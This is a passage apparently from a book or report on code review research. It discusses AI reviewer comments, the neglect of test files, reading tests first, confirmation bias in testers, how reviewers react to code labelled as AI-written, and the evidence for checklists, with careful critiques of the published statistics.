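A simpler arrangement would be to send the AI's review to the author before anyone else sees the change. The author could correct the easy mistakes, and the human reviewer would then read better code without a list of comments beside it. Tufano and colleagues mention this use but didn't test it. This arrangement wouldn't remove the effect of the AI's silence, since the reviewer would still know that an AI had reviewed the code.

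No experiment has compared these arrangements, but a company that already uses an AI reviewer could do so without seeding any defects. It could show the AI's comments immediately on a random half of its changes, and on the other half only after the human reviewer has submitted a first pass. It could count the confirmed problems that people reported but the AI missed. If early comments narrow the search, people should report fewer of these problems when they see the comments first. The company could also record how much longer the delayed reviews took, and decide whether finding the extra problems was worth the time for every change or only for risky ones.

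## Test files and reviewing tests first

Passing tests can make code look approved, much as an AI reviewer's silence can. In the experiment that showed some reviewers a colleague's comment, some who missed a corner case said they had assumed the tests covered all such cases, although they could have checked the tests on the same page.

### How a defective test hides a defect

Developers call the code being tested production code, to distinguish it from the code in test files. Each test normally contains an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if the result isn't the expected one.

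The tests for the library's first fee calculator covered books two and five days late, so they missed the 60-cent charge on the third day, which should have been free. A test for that day would have exposed the defect, but only if the test itself was right. Both of these versions pass:

```
A   void threeDaysLate() {
        calculator.fee(3);
    }

B   void threeDaysLate() {
        assertEquals(60, calculator.fee(3));
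    }
```

Version A runs the calculator but has no assertion, so it passes whatever fee the calculator returns. Version B expects 60 cents, perhaps because the author ran the calculator and copied its output. The test will fail as soon as someone corrects the calculator, and a developer who trusts the test may then put the defect back.

Teams often judge their tests by code coverage, which *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the share of production code that the tests run. Coverage wouldn't reveal any of these problems, because the two original tests already run every line of the calculator. Running the tests wouldn't reveal them either, because it shows only whether the code and the tests agree. In version B both use the wrong fee, so someone has to compare them with the library's rule to notice the mistake.

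*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Vahabzadeh and colleagues in which about half of the projects had bugs in their test code. Most of these bugs caused false alarms, where a test fails although the program is correct. A false alarm wastes time, but developers notice it. Vahabzadeh and colleagues called the other kind "silent horrors", because the test passes and the defect in the program stays hidden. Code review is one of the few chances to catch these bugs.

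### Fewer comments on tests

Spadini and colleagues collected 654,570 reviews from OpenStack, Qt and the programming environment Eclipse, and kept the 374,071 that involved source code. They compared how often test files and production files received comments, using only reviews with fewer than 50 files and at least one comment. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 68,892 pull requests from six large GitHub projects.

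| Projects | Files in the change | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse, OpenStack, Qt | Both kinds | 43% | 29% | 1.90 |
| Six GitHub projects | Both kinds | 36% | 27% | 1.54 |
| Eclipse, OpenStack, Qt | Only one kind | 44% | 48% | 0.86 |
| Six GitHub projects | Only one kind | 39% | 38% | 1.05 |

When a change contained both test and production files, the test files were about one-third less likely to get a comment, and in the GitHub projects about one-quarter less likely. The 2018 paper says test files were "almost 2 times less likely" to be discussed, but that treats the odds ratio of 1.90 as a ratio of probabilities.

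Projects also varied widely around the average. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, test files were slightly more likely to get a comment than production files. In the code editor VS Code, the odds of getting a comment were almost three times as high for production files, and only 236 of the project's 24,796 review comments were on tests.

Test files tend to come late in the alphabetical list, so part of the gap could be due to their position. Fregnan and colleagues modelled comments on Java projects, holding constant position, the number of changed lines and the number of commenters. A test file's odds of getting any comment were still about half those of other files (coefficient −0.707, e^(−0.707) ≈ 0.49). This difference is larger than the one between the first and last of five files. Among files that did get comments, tests got about 35 percent fewer. The results were similar for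 the first version of each change, before authors had added tests in response to reviewers.

### Neglect or a reasonable choice

A reviewer who comments less on tests may be neglecting to read them properly, but the tests may also contain fewer problems, or problems that matter less.

Reviewers can apparently find plenty to say about tests, since test files in test-only changes were about as likely to get a comment as production files in production-only changes. But a test-only change may be unusual, such as a reorganization of the whole test suite, while the tests that accompany a new feature often follow a familiar pattern. Part of the rise from 29 to 48 percent is also automatic, because both percentages come from reviews with at least one comment, and any comment on a file in a test-only change has to be on a test.

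Spadini and colleagues argue that tests deserve as much care as production code because they are as likely to have defects. Of the nine file characteristics they compared, whether a file was a test was the weakest predictor of later bug fixes. They identified bug fixes from commit messages, which weakens this evidence. Developers often add a test in the same commit as a bug fix, so a sound test file can look as if it had needed repair. Defective test files are also likely to be missed, because a silent test bug may never lead to a fix.

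Their interviews with 12 developers are better evidence of neglect. Five said they sometimes skip the test files during a review, because it's enough that the files are there. One of them added, "maybe we trust too much sometimes". Another developer said that a manager will call about a bug in production but not about a bug in a test. Others said that companies reward developers for delivering features on time, and that the benefits of good tests come much later.

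Some of the reasons were practical. Review tools don't show a test beside the code it tests, so reviewers have to switch between files and match names. Version B's wrong value is a delocalized defect, since nothing in the test file shows that the third day should be free. Tests are also mostly new code, which three interviewees found harder to review than an edit. With an edit, reviewers can at least ask why the author changed the line. Two interviewees got around these problems by opening the whole change in their own programming environment, though that is slow for a large program.

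When reviewers did comment on tests, they seldom discussed whether the tests would catch a defect. In a sample of 600 comments from the 2018 study, about 5 percent were about tested or untested paths through the code, and about 3 percent were about assertions. Many of the rest dealt with naming, style or what the code was for.

Comment counts alone can't show whether reviewers neglect tests. A team could learn more from mutation testing, in which a tool makes small errors in the program, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap. Tests that drew no comments should have few gaps if reviewers stayed silent because the tests were good, but about as many as the other tests had when submitted if reviewers hadn't read them. To judge whether the gaps matter, the team could check how often a correct test would have caught the bugs that reached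 users.

### When tests run automatically

Reviewers may also rely on automated test runs instead of reviewing the tests themselves. GitHub Actions, introduced in 2019, lets a project run its tests automatically on every change and shows the results to reviewers. Sun and colleagues compared each of the six projects in the year before it adopted GitHub Actions and the year after.

In pandas and Spark, two data-processing projects, the typical share of test files with a comment fell immediately after adoption. In three of the other projects, it was at or near zero throughout, so it had little room to fall. Across all six projects, the balance between comments on production code and on tests didn't shift significantly (p = 0.54). After the researchers excluded VS Code as an outlier, the odds ratio in favor of production code rose by about 39 percent (p = 0.007). The "sharp pivot toward production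 code" described in the paper's abstract therefore depends on leaving out one project after seeing the results.

A project that adopted GitHub Actions may also have already been running its tests automatically through another service. The decline in pandas and Spark may have had some other cause. Sun and colleagues warn teams not to treat passing checks as proof that the tests are good. That advice is sound whether or not GitHub Actions caused the decline, because versions A and B would both pass.

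### The experiment on reading tests first

If reviewers give tests too little attention, they could read the tests before the production code. Supporters of this practice, called test-driven code review, also argue that tests explain what a change is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested the practice in an online experiment with 92 developers, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience.

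The researchers took two real changes from a Java version of Pac-Man that the participants didn't know. One added a feature with its tests, and the other restructured some code and added a test. Together, the changes contained nine bugs, such as a wrong boundary check, and five maintainability issues, such as misleading documentation or a function that did more than it should. The researchers had deliberately inserted nearly all of these problems.

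Each participant reviewed one change and could then review the other, which produced 154 reviews. The tool randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions: tests first, production code first, or production code only. In the first two conditions, participants clicked a button to see the other part. The researchers told everyone to look for bugs and maintainability issues.

| | Tests first | Production first | Production only |
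|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Average review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Participants who saw the tests first found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many of the maintainability issues in the production code. These were the only statistically significant differences (both p < 0.01). Two experienced developers rated the comments without knowing which condition they came from, and saw no significant difference in quality.

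The gain in test bugs suggests that reviewers who start with production code miss many test bugs they could have found. This is the most direct evidence that inattention is part of the problem. However, the researchers couldn't be sure that everyone clicked the button to open the second part, so some people in the production-first condition may never have seen the tests, and vice versa. They repeated the analysis using only the part each participant saw first and got very similar results. The effect could be smaller in an ordinary tool, where the second part is just further down the page.

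People often exaggerate the gain. The paper reports an odds ratio of 3.49, which it describes as "almost 250% more chances" of finding a test bug. Bacchelli changes this to "250% more likely" in *Code review effectiveness*, the slides for his talk. An increase from 17 to 40 percent makes finding a bug 135 percent more likely. The odds ratio itself also seems to be a mistake. The paper's regression table gives a coefficient of 1.179 for test bugs, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.25, and the raw percentages give the same ratio. The coefficient for maintainability issues, −1.25, would give 3.49 without its minus sign. The true odds ratio could be much smaller or larger than 3.25, since the published standard error gives a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 8.1.

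### The price of starting with tests

Participants who reviewed the tests first found fewer maintainability issues, which looks like the usual trade-off of changing the review order. Reviews took about as long in both orders, so participants who spent more time on the tests probably had less for the production code.

The size of this loss is uncertain because it depends on very few issues. In the regression, the odds of finding a maintainability issue in production code were 94 percent lower in the second change than in the first. Most of the issues found there must therefore have come from the first change, which had only two maintainability issues, including any in its tests. With different issues, the loss could have been much larger or smaller. The paper's counts of participants and reviews are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 93 developers, and the table of reviews by condition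 adds up to 182 instead of 154, so it's unclear how many reviews each percentage represents.

Spadini and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that automated code analyzers could make up for the loss, since these tools can detect several kinds of maintainability issue. An analyzer can report an unused variable, but it will have more trouble detecting a comment that describes the wrong behavior, which was one of the issue types in the experiment.

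The experiment can't establish that order makes no difference to finding bugs in production code, although the researchers conclude this and Bacchelli writes "same likelihood" in his slides. Participants found 28 percent of these bugs with tests first and 33 percent with production code first, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect modest effects. Reviewers who start with tests may therefore also miss a few more production bugs.

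Reviewers who read the tests first found 28 percent of the bugs, the same as reviewers who never saw any tests, so the result also doesn't support the claim that tests help reviewers understand the code well enough to find more bugs. Nobody knew the program beforehand, so any explanation the tests offered should have been especially useful.

### Why few reviewers start with tests

Spadini and colleagues also interviewed nine participants and surveyed 103 other developers. Of those surveyed, 5 percent said they always start with the tests, 13 percent almost always, 42 percent occasionally, and 40 percent never or almost never. These figures probably overstate how common this is among developers in general, because the survey excluded anyone who said they don't review test files.

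Comments on real changes also suggest that starting with tests is uncommon. Bouraffa and colleagues found that, among reviews of changes to both test and production files that departed from alphabetical order, only 29 percent were tests-first. Most of the others began with production code. Test files usually come last alphabetically, so a review that starts with them will nearly always be out of order, and the tests-first share of all reviews must be lower.

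Sun and colleagues found that the first comment was on a test file in only 26 percent of the pull requests that changed both test and production files. They infer that reviewers look at production code first. But tests received 24 percent of all comments in such pull requests, so a first comment was about as likely to be on a test as any other comment. The 26 percent may just reflect how little reviewers comment on tests at any stage.

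The most common objection to reviewing tests first in the survey was that production code matters more. One respondent wrote, "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get", and preferred to be sloppy with the tests. That is a reasonable choice if attention does fade towards the end of a review. Thirteen respondents said they can't judge a test until they know what the code does. Another 15 start with production code because the tool shows it first, and a different default order might be enough to change their habits.

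By contrast, 18 respondents valued tests as a short overview of what the code is meant to do. Six decide whether to start with the tests based on how well they know the code, and one said they do so only when the code is unfamiliar.

Reading tests first works only if the tests are right. One developer interviewed for the 2018 study would have liked to start with tests but found them too poor, because authors "test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". Version B is such a test. A reviewer who reads it first sees a 60-cent fee for a book three days late, then finds that the calculator charges that amount. Unless they already know the library's rule, the test anchors them to the wrong answer. It would be safer to read the description of the change and work out what the fee should be on the third day before opening either file.

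## What reviewers expect before they read

A reviewer who knows the right fee in advance still has to choose which cases to check, and people tend to choose cases they expect to come out right. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this habit in 1960 with a puzzle about numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) describe an experiment in which Wason told each participant that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover the rule, participants wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter said whether each set fit. They were supposed to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

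Someone who suspects the rule is "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit, but the actual rule is any three numbers in ascending order, so every set that goes up by two will fit and none can expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose it, because that set fits the rule but not the guess. Testing only examples that should fit one's guess is called a positive test strategy.

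The library's loan desk, with its accidental limit of $1,000 instead of $10, can mislead a reviewer in the same way. If the reviewer imagines borrowers who owe nothing, $3 and $9, the desk correctly lends to all of them. The program's rule is broader than the intended one, just as Wason's rule was broader than the guess, so only a borrower the desk should refuse, such as someone who owes $12, reveals the defect.

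Gidney (2014) describes a program that compares two pieces of text while ignoring capitalization. A typo made it compare the first text with itself, so the result was always "equal". All the tests passed because "false" was not the correct result for any of them. Gidney explains that "we were thinking in terms of satisfying instead of rejecting".

Positive tests can also find defects. A test of the free third day would have found a defect in the library's first fee calculator. Positive tests find the mistake when a program accepts too little, but not when it accepts too much. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which mistake the author has made, so they need both positive and negative tests.

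### Experiments with software testers

In several experiments in the 1990s, researchers looked for this strategy among people testing software. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested programs against a specification, a written description of what the software should do. Participants tended to test only the functions that the specification described. Expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

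Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, also varied whether the programs contained errors. They found the bias in every condition, and errors in the program sometimes made it stronger. In a second study, they asked testers to think aloud and concluded that the testers got most of their ideas about what to test from the specification.

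Reviewers usually have no full specification, so the description of the change may serve as one. "Lend to anyone who owes less than $10" and "refuse anyone who owes $10 or more" state the same rule, but the second brings to mind a borrower who should be refused. Authors could easily mention such cases in their descriptions, though these experiments didn't test whether that would help reviewers.

The best-known number comes from *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of the group's work that first appeared in 1993. Testers ran about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests meant to challenge it. The ratio doesn't show how many defects this habit caused testers to miss, and it could even be reasonable for a program with many functions and few ways to misuse it.

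### Measuring the bias in developers

Developers who are more prone to confirmation bias might write code with more defects. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, tested this idea with 36 employees of a large telecommunications company and 28 graduate students of computer engineering. They used the number task and another of Wason's puzzles, in which four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, K, 3 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back.

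The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People often choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break it. They may be looking for confirmation or just picking the symbols the rule mentions. The researchers included versions with "not" in the rule to tell these explanations apart.

The students answered about 60 percent of the abstract card questions correctly, while groups of employees averaged between 13 and 33 percent. Experience made little difference among either students or employees, except that experienced students answered 83 percent of the card questions about software correctly, compared with 72 percent for other students. In Calikli and colleagues' larger sample of 88 people, experience also had no significant relation to how people tested their guesses in the number task.

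Both papers conclude that training in logic reduces confirmation bias. That could be true, but participants chose whether to take a graduate degree. People who enjoy abstract puzzles may be more likely to start one, and employees with a release to finish may put less effort into a card game.

Calikli and Bener then compared the puzzle results of the company's developers with the defects in their code over ten releases. They found 124 combinations of developers who had worked on the same files, and averaged the results within each combination. A regression on these averages accounted for 42 percent of the variation in the share of files with defects.

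This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. The 124 combinations came from a team of 17 developers, so the same people appear in many of them, but the regression treats the combinations as independent. The measures also include the time people took to solve the puzzles, which may reflect general ability or patience more than bias.

Calikli and colleagues also report a "direct correlation" between confirmation bias and defects, but the comparison included only five developers. In the table, Wason's index is the number of tries that contradict a participant's current guess divided by the number that agree with it, so a higher index means less bias.

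| Developer | Share of files with defects | Wason's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.82 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.75 |

The two developers with the fewest defective files scored as the most biased on this index. The researchers' conclusion depends mostly on Developer 1, who gave up on the number task and took longest over the written questions. The results for testers are also puzzling, since those who reported more bugs than average showed more bias. The researchers suggest these testers may have been working on worse code.

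### From testing to review

Most of this research is about writing and testing code. A tester chooses an input, runs the program and sees the result, while a reviewer usually reads the code and imagines the result. Reading could make the bias less harmful, because anyone who looks at the loan desk's line can see the number 1000. It could also make the bias more harmful, because the computer doesn't correct a reviewer who imagines the wrong result. The bias probably carries over to reviewers to some extent, but experiments on testers can't show how many defects reviewers miss because of it.

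Jetzen and colleagues designed a review tool to counteract biases. It had a comment form with three empty fields for possible solutions, to encourage reviewers under time pressure to consider alternatives. Participants offered only one solution, and some felt overwhelmed. In the next version, the researchers replaced the form with a search function.

Even a successful form might not have reduced the bias, because it asks for several ways to fix a problem the reviewer has already found. The reviewer of the loan desk needed a reason to look for a problem.

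The researchers also designed a feature for tired reviewers that takes them through the author's explanation of each edit before the review begins. Everyone who tried it went through all the edits. But the researchers noted that the explanations could bias the reviewer's comments, a serious drawback in a tool meant to remove bias.

Only eight people took part in these tests, three in the first two rounds and five in the last. The tests assessed whether the tool was easy and pleasant to use, and the researchers left its psychological effects for future work. The study therefore offers ideas worth testing but no evidence that any of them reduces confirmation bias.

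### When a label says that AI wrote the code

Reviewers also have expectations about authors. Khojah and colleagues studied what happens when reviewers believe that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, wrote part of the code. Their 32 participants worked at 20 organizations and averaged seven years of industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, adapted from popular open-source projects.

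People had written all of the code. The researchers used versions from before October 2021, when AI coding tools weren't yet in common use, and told participants that their imaginary employer allowed an AI called CodeForgeAI if developers labeled its work. In two of the four files, they labeled one or two segments of 2 to 25 lines. The label highlighted the segment and gave the tool's name, a date and the prompt the developer had supposedly typed. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment labeled and others saw it unlabeled.

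Participants looked at code longer when it had a label. The researchers estimate an increase of about 39 percent (0.33 on a natural-log scale). The 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 75 percent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

The paper's figure of up to 60 percent more time comes from the single 25-line segment, where participants spent an extra 15 seconds. On a six-line segment they spent about 5 seconds more, an increase of a third, and on very short segments the label made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the effect grows with code complexity. That seems plausible, but the study used only seven segments, and the estimates for each are imprecise.

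The label had almost no effect on the length of participants' eye movements, which the researchers treat as a measure of thoroughness. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so a change of much more than 10 percent in either direction is unlikely. The researchers conclude from this that reviewers gave labeled code the "same scrutiny". But someone can think harder about a line without moving their eyes differently, so the measure could miss a real change in care.

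Looking longer also doesn't prove that participants reviewed better. The researchers had put faults into the files, and participants wrote comments and chose whether to approve each change. But the researchers told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, and didn't count who found which faults. The extra time may or may not have helped people find more.

It's also uncertain whether the mention of AI caused the extra time. Only the labeled code had highlighting and a prompt, so participants who saw the label also had more to read and compare with the code. Fourteen of them said they used the prompt, either as a requirement for the code to meet or as an explanation of what it did. A note with the same highlighting and a request to a human colleague might have had a similar effect. An experiment could test this by giving every segment such a note and changing only the name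 of the author.

### What reviewers said they looked for

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed. The other 12 said they had looked for different things, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more expected the logic to be right and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic.

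These expectations can be self-confirming, like a guess in the number task. A reviewer who checks only the style of AI-written code will rarely find a mistake in its logic, and so has little reason to stop trusting the logic. More experience won't correct this belief unless someone else finds the defects and the reviewer hears about them.

One participant, a game developer, described giving human authors the benefit of the doubt. When a person wrote strangely complex code, the developer assumed "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI just looked strange. Either reaction could be wrong, since the person may have been confused and the AI may have handled a rare case that the reviewer has forgotten.

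People's stated trust in code poorly predicted how long they looked at it. A test manager who trusted AI-written code more than human-written code reported giving it little attention and no extra time, but spent longer on the labelled files.

### Labels in earlier experiments

Researchers had studied the effect of labelling code as machine-written before chatbots could write useful code. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to review six bug fixes for a Java charting program. They randomly attributed three to a human developer and three to jGenProg, a program that repairs code automatically. Yabesi and colleagues later used the same charting program with 37 students, but varied the author's description and the fix's priority. The author was described as either a "Senior Developer" at $100 an hour or a "Developer" at $40,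 and the priority was high or low.

| Study | Label | Average time | Accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Machine | 348 s | 60% | 65% |
| Bertram and colleagues | Human | 350 s | 52% | 60% |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Senior author | 429 s | 54% | 68% |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Junior author | 420 s | 57% | 65% |
| Yabesi and colleagues | High priority | 449 s | 56% | 70% |
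| Yabesi and colleagues | Low priority | 406 s | 50% | 63% |

Students spent 43 seconds longer on high-priority fixes (p = 0.04), the only statistically significant difference in the table. They also rated those fixes as better overall, although 68 percent of the students said urgency didn't affect their decisions. Their judgments were correct seven percentage points more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The first study is even less able to rule out an effect on accuracy, because with about 30 reviews for each label, the true difference could be more than 20 points.

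Bertram and colleagues found that the students spent more time on the class and methods containing the fix when it had a human label, and more time on the tests when it had a machine label. This evidence is fragile, because it comes from ten people and the published test statistic looks slightly too small for the significance the paper reports.

If the shift is real, it could help or harm the review. Automatic repair programs search for edits that make the tests pass, and sometimes those edits don't solve the problem, so it makes sense to check whether the tests are strict enough. But the students took equally long with both labels, so any extra time on the tests left less for the code. A reviewer who only confirms that the tests pass learns nothing new, because the program already chose the fix for passing them.

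The students' opinions of the two supposed authors were also too mixed to fit on a single scale from distrust to trust. They rated fixes labeled as human-written higher for readability and style, but those labeled as machine-written higher for overall quality, and they were more comfortable giving the machine a critical task.

Yabesi and colleagues found that students looked more at the relevant methods when the label named a senior author, but they found no effect on accuracy or acceptance. However, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* reports that seniority biased reviews and that disclosing AI use did not.

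### Pictures of authors in a brain scanner

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recruited 37 students to review 60 real changes while in a scanner that recorded their brain activity. Before each change, participants saw a picture of its supposed author (a man, a woman or a computer avatar) for five seconds. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change, which was usually less than ten lines long. The researchers attributed the same change to different authors for different participants.

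| Supposed author | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 s |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 s |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 s |

Acceptance rates differed significantly across the three groups (p < 0.05). The researchers conclude that participants were less likely to accept changes from machines, but the machine's rate was less than two percentage points below the man's, and a simple comparison of those two gives a p-value of about 0.5. The higher rate for women stands out more, so the study is weak evidence of a general prejudice against machine-written code.

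Participants showed a clearer prejudice in their comments. They described machine-labeled changes as worse 23 times and as better 8 times, although people had written all of the changes. One student found the machine-labeled code "more confusing and harder to read".

The brain scans don't help explain any of this. Huang and colleagues trained a program to tell male reviewers from female ones by how their brain activity differed between changes attributed to women and changes attributed to men. It was right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That result concerns the reviewer's gender, not reactions to a machine. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants accepted the right changes, so it can't show whether either group reviewed more accurately.

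The experimental setting probably exaggerates the author's importance. Participants saw the author's face for five seconds and then had to decide within 25 seconds, which reviewers rarely do. With so little time to read the code, participants had more reason to rely on the picture.

### Trust and suspicion

Reviewers who expect a colleague's code to be good may stop looking too early, approving it once they have checked that it handles the ordinary cases. There is a hint of this in the brain-scan experiment, where participants accepted more of the changes attributed to women and decided on them about a second sooner. But nobody knows whether they accepted any bad changes as a result, and none of these label experiments shows that trust in an author caused reviewers to miss a defect.

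The opposite risk is that suspicious reviewers spend more time without finding more. Fifteen extra seconds on 25 lines is trivial, but at that rate 500 lines would take five minutes longer. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time would have to spend five minutes less on something else, perhaps the unlabeled code in the same change. Khojah and colleagues don't report whether people spent less time on the code around a labeled segment. If people did, labeling one file could have much the same effect as moving another file down the list.

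A reviewer can react to who wrote the code without being biased. These experiments used identical code so that any effect had to come from the label, but participants couldn't have known that. In ordinary work, the author's identity often helps predict defects, and a team that has found many mistakes in one tool's code is right to spend longer on it. The reaction becomes an error when it is stronger than the evidence supports or continues after the evidence has changed. For example, reviewers may still be judging current AI by the mistakes of tools they used years ago.

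Suspicion also doesn't stop a reviewer from using a positive test strategy. A reviewer who distrusts whoever wrote the loan desk may read its one line three times, imagine a borrower who owes a few dollars each time, and conclude that it works. A trusting reviewer who asks whom the desk should refuse, and tries someone who owes $12, will find the defect in seconds.

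## Checklists, guided reading and focused instructions

A team can give every reviewer a written prompt, such as "For each condition, try a case that the code should reject," instead of relying on each one to think of the borrower who owes $12. Written prompts like this have a long history in software inspection, which Michael Fagan formalized in 1976. Inspectors usually study the code alone before they meet, and researchers have tested many kinds of instructions for that stage.

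### Reading techniques from formal inspection

Researchers call a set of instructions for finding defects in a document a reading technique, and they call reading without one "ad hoc".

| Technique | How it directs attention |
|---|---|
| Checklist | Readers answer questions about common kinds of defect |
| Usage-based | Readers follow the tasks that people use the program for, starting with the most important |
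| Perspective-based | Readers take a role, such as tester, and produce something that role needs, such as test cases |
| Systematic | Readers start with the code that depends least on other code, and summarize what each method does |
| Use-case | Readers predict the result of a user's action, then trace the action from method to method |

A reader's perspective can change which cases they consider. Someone reviewing the library's loan desk as a tester would have to write down several borrowers and the right decision for each, and might well include one the desk should refuse.

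*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports on 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. The developers worked in pairs on modules of 375 to 915 lines, using a checklist for one module and perspective-based reading for another. Pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading and spent less time per defect. The researchers combined three small studies to reach this result because several comparisons were inconclusive in a single study.

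The researchers counted the distinct defects that each pair found. Two people with the same checklist look for the same things, while a tester and a maintainer overlap less. Some of the gain may therefore have come from dividing the work, which wouldn't help a reviewer working alone.

In an experiment with people working alone, the checklist did better than the systematic and use-case techniques, the last two in the table. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood designed those two techniques to help readers with related code in separate places and with the difference between a program's text and its behavior when it runs. They argue in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* that readers need help with both. In the last of Dunsmore's experiments, students found an average of 7.3 of the 14 defects with a checklist, 6.2 with the systematic technique and 5.7 with use cases. They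 also finished soonest with the checklist.

The differences could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and the checklist had an advantage because the researchers had based it on what they learned in their two earlier experiments. There was no ad hoc group, so the result doesn't show that a checklist is better than none. In the earlier hotel experiment, systematic readers didn't find significantly more defects than ad hoc readers, but between them they found every defect that all the ad hoc readers had missed.

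*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) summarizes studies that directly compared checklists with ad hoc reading, and their results were mixed. In one study, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Another study of students found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of requirements documents found no significant difference in the number of defects detected.

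### A checklist that steps through the code

*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* tested checklists with junior professional developers in an ordinary-looking review tool. Seventy Java developers from an outsourcing company in India took part, and the analysis covers 67 of them. About 72 percent didn't regularly review code, and 39 had already worked at least eight hours that day.

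The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions: no guidance, a checklist or a guided checklist. Everyone reviewed the three jEdit changes from the study of working memory capacity. The checklist had 18 questions adapted from ones used at Microsoft. At least one question was relevant to each defect, but none gave away a defect's location. The guided checklist had the same questions, but the tool led participants through them, starting with general questions and then going through each class and method.

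This table applies both procedures to an invented question about the library's loan desk:

| | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Question | For each method: is every limit correct? | For the method `mayBorrow`: is every limit correct? |
| Other questions | All visible in a bar beside the code | Hidden unless they apply to this piece of code |
| Code | The reviewer finds the methods | The tool highlights `mayBorrow` |
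| Next step | The reviewer chooses, and can finish with questions unanswered | The reviewer must mark the question as checked before the tool moves on |

With the ordinary checklist, reviewers have to remember which methods they have checked for which problems. The guided version removes that burden, but a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted lines won't see the fee's unit, which is in another file. A tool that divides a change into methods may make local defects easier to find without helping with delocalized ones.

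Participants found very few defects under any condition. In each change, the median participant in every group found none. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Change | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 defects) | 7.4% (6 found by 27 people) | 13.6% (9 by 22) | 20.0% (9 by 15) |
| Large change A (9 defects) | 8.5% (20 by 26) | 7.4% (12 by 18) | 5.9% (8 by 15) |
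| Large change B (10 defects) | 1.2% (3 by 25) | 4.0% (8 by 20) | 2.3% (3 by 13) |

The more experienced participants in the working memory study found a several times larger share of the same defects than the less experienced group did. The reviews may have been too hard for the less experienced group, who also did poorly on questions about what the code did.

The researchers suggest that the guided checklist helped with the small change and the ordinary checklist helped with change B, but both suggestions are based on only a handful of defects found. The guided checklist's advantage in the small change was significant at first (p < 0.05) but disappeared after the researchers adjusted for cognitive load, stress, review time and hours worked. In change B, people with the ordinary checklist found more defects per hour (p < 0.05), but the evidence that they found a larger share of the defects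 was weaker (p < 0.1).

The researchers made 16 comparisons of this kind and treated any p-value below 0.1 as significant, so chance alone would produce one or two positive results on average. Guidance and the order of the changes together explained at most 6 percent of the variation in the share of defects found. The researchers concluded that they couldn't establish a strong link between guidance and performance.

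Participants who used the guided checklist also took longer, averaging 82 minutes on the three reviews compared with 51 minutes without guidance. The medians were much closer, at 53 and 42 minutes, so a few very slow reviews account for much of the gap between the averages. The researchers think that the fixed steps became a burden in longer reviews and that reviewers need the freedom to choose how they work through the code. This is consistent with the low result for change A, but that result could also be due to chance.

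### Higher load and better results

After each review, participants rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, half about how demanding the task was and half about how much mental effort they had put into it. The average of these ratings was their cognitive load score.

In the small change, each extra point of cognitive load was associated with finding 7.5 percentage points more of the defects (p < 0.05). The association was weaker in change A and absent in change B. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the checklists were meant to improve performance by reducing load.

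The questionnaire may explain this. Someone who gives up on a difficult change after a few minutes has put in little effort and can truthfully report a low score. Someone who keeps working until they understand the code will score higher and has a better chance of finding a defect. Cognitive load theory predicts that people do better when unnecessary demands are removed, not when they try less hard, so a single score that combines demand with effort can't test it.

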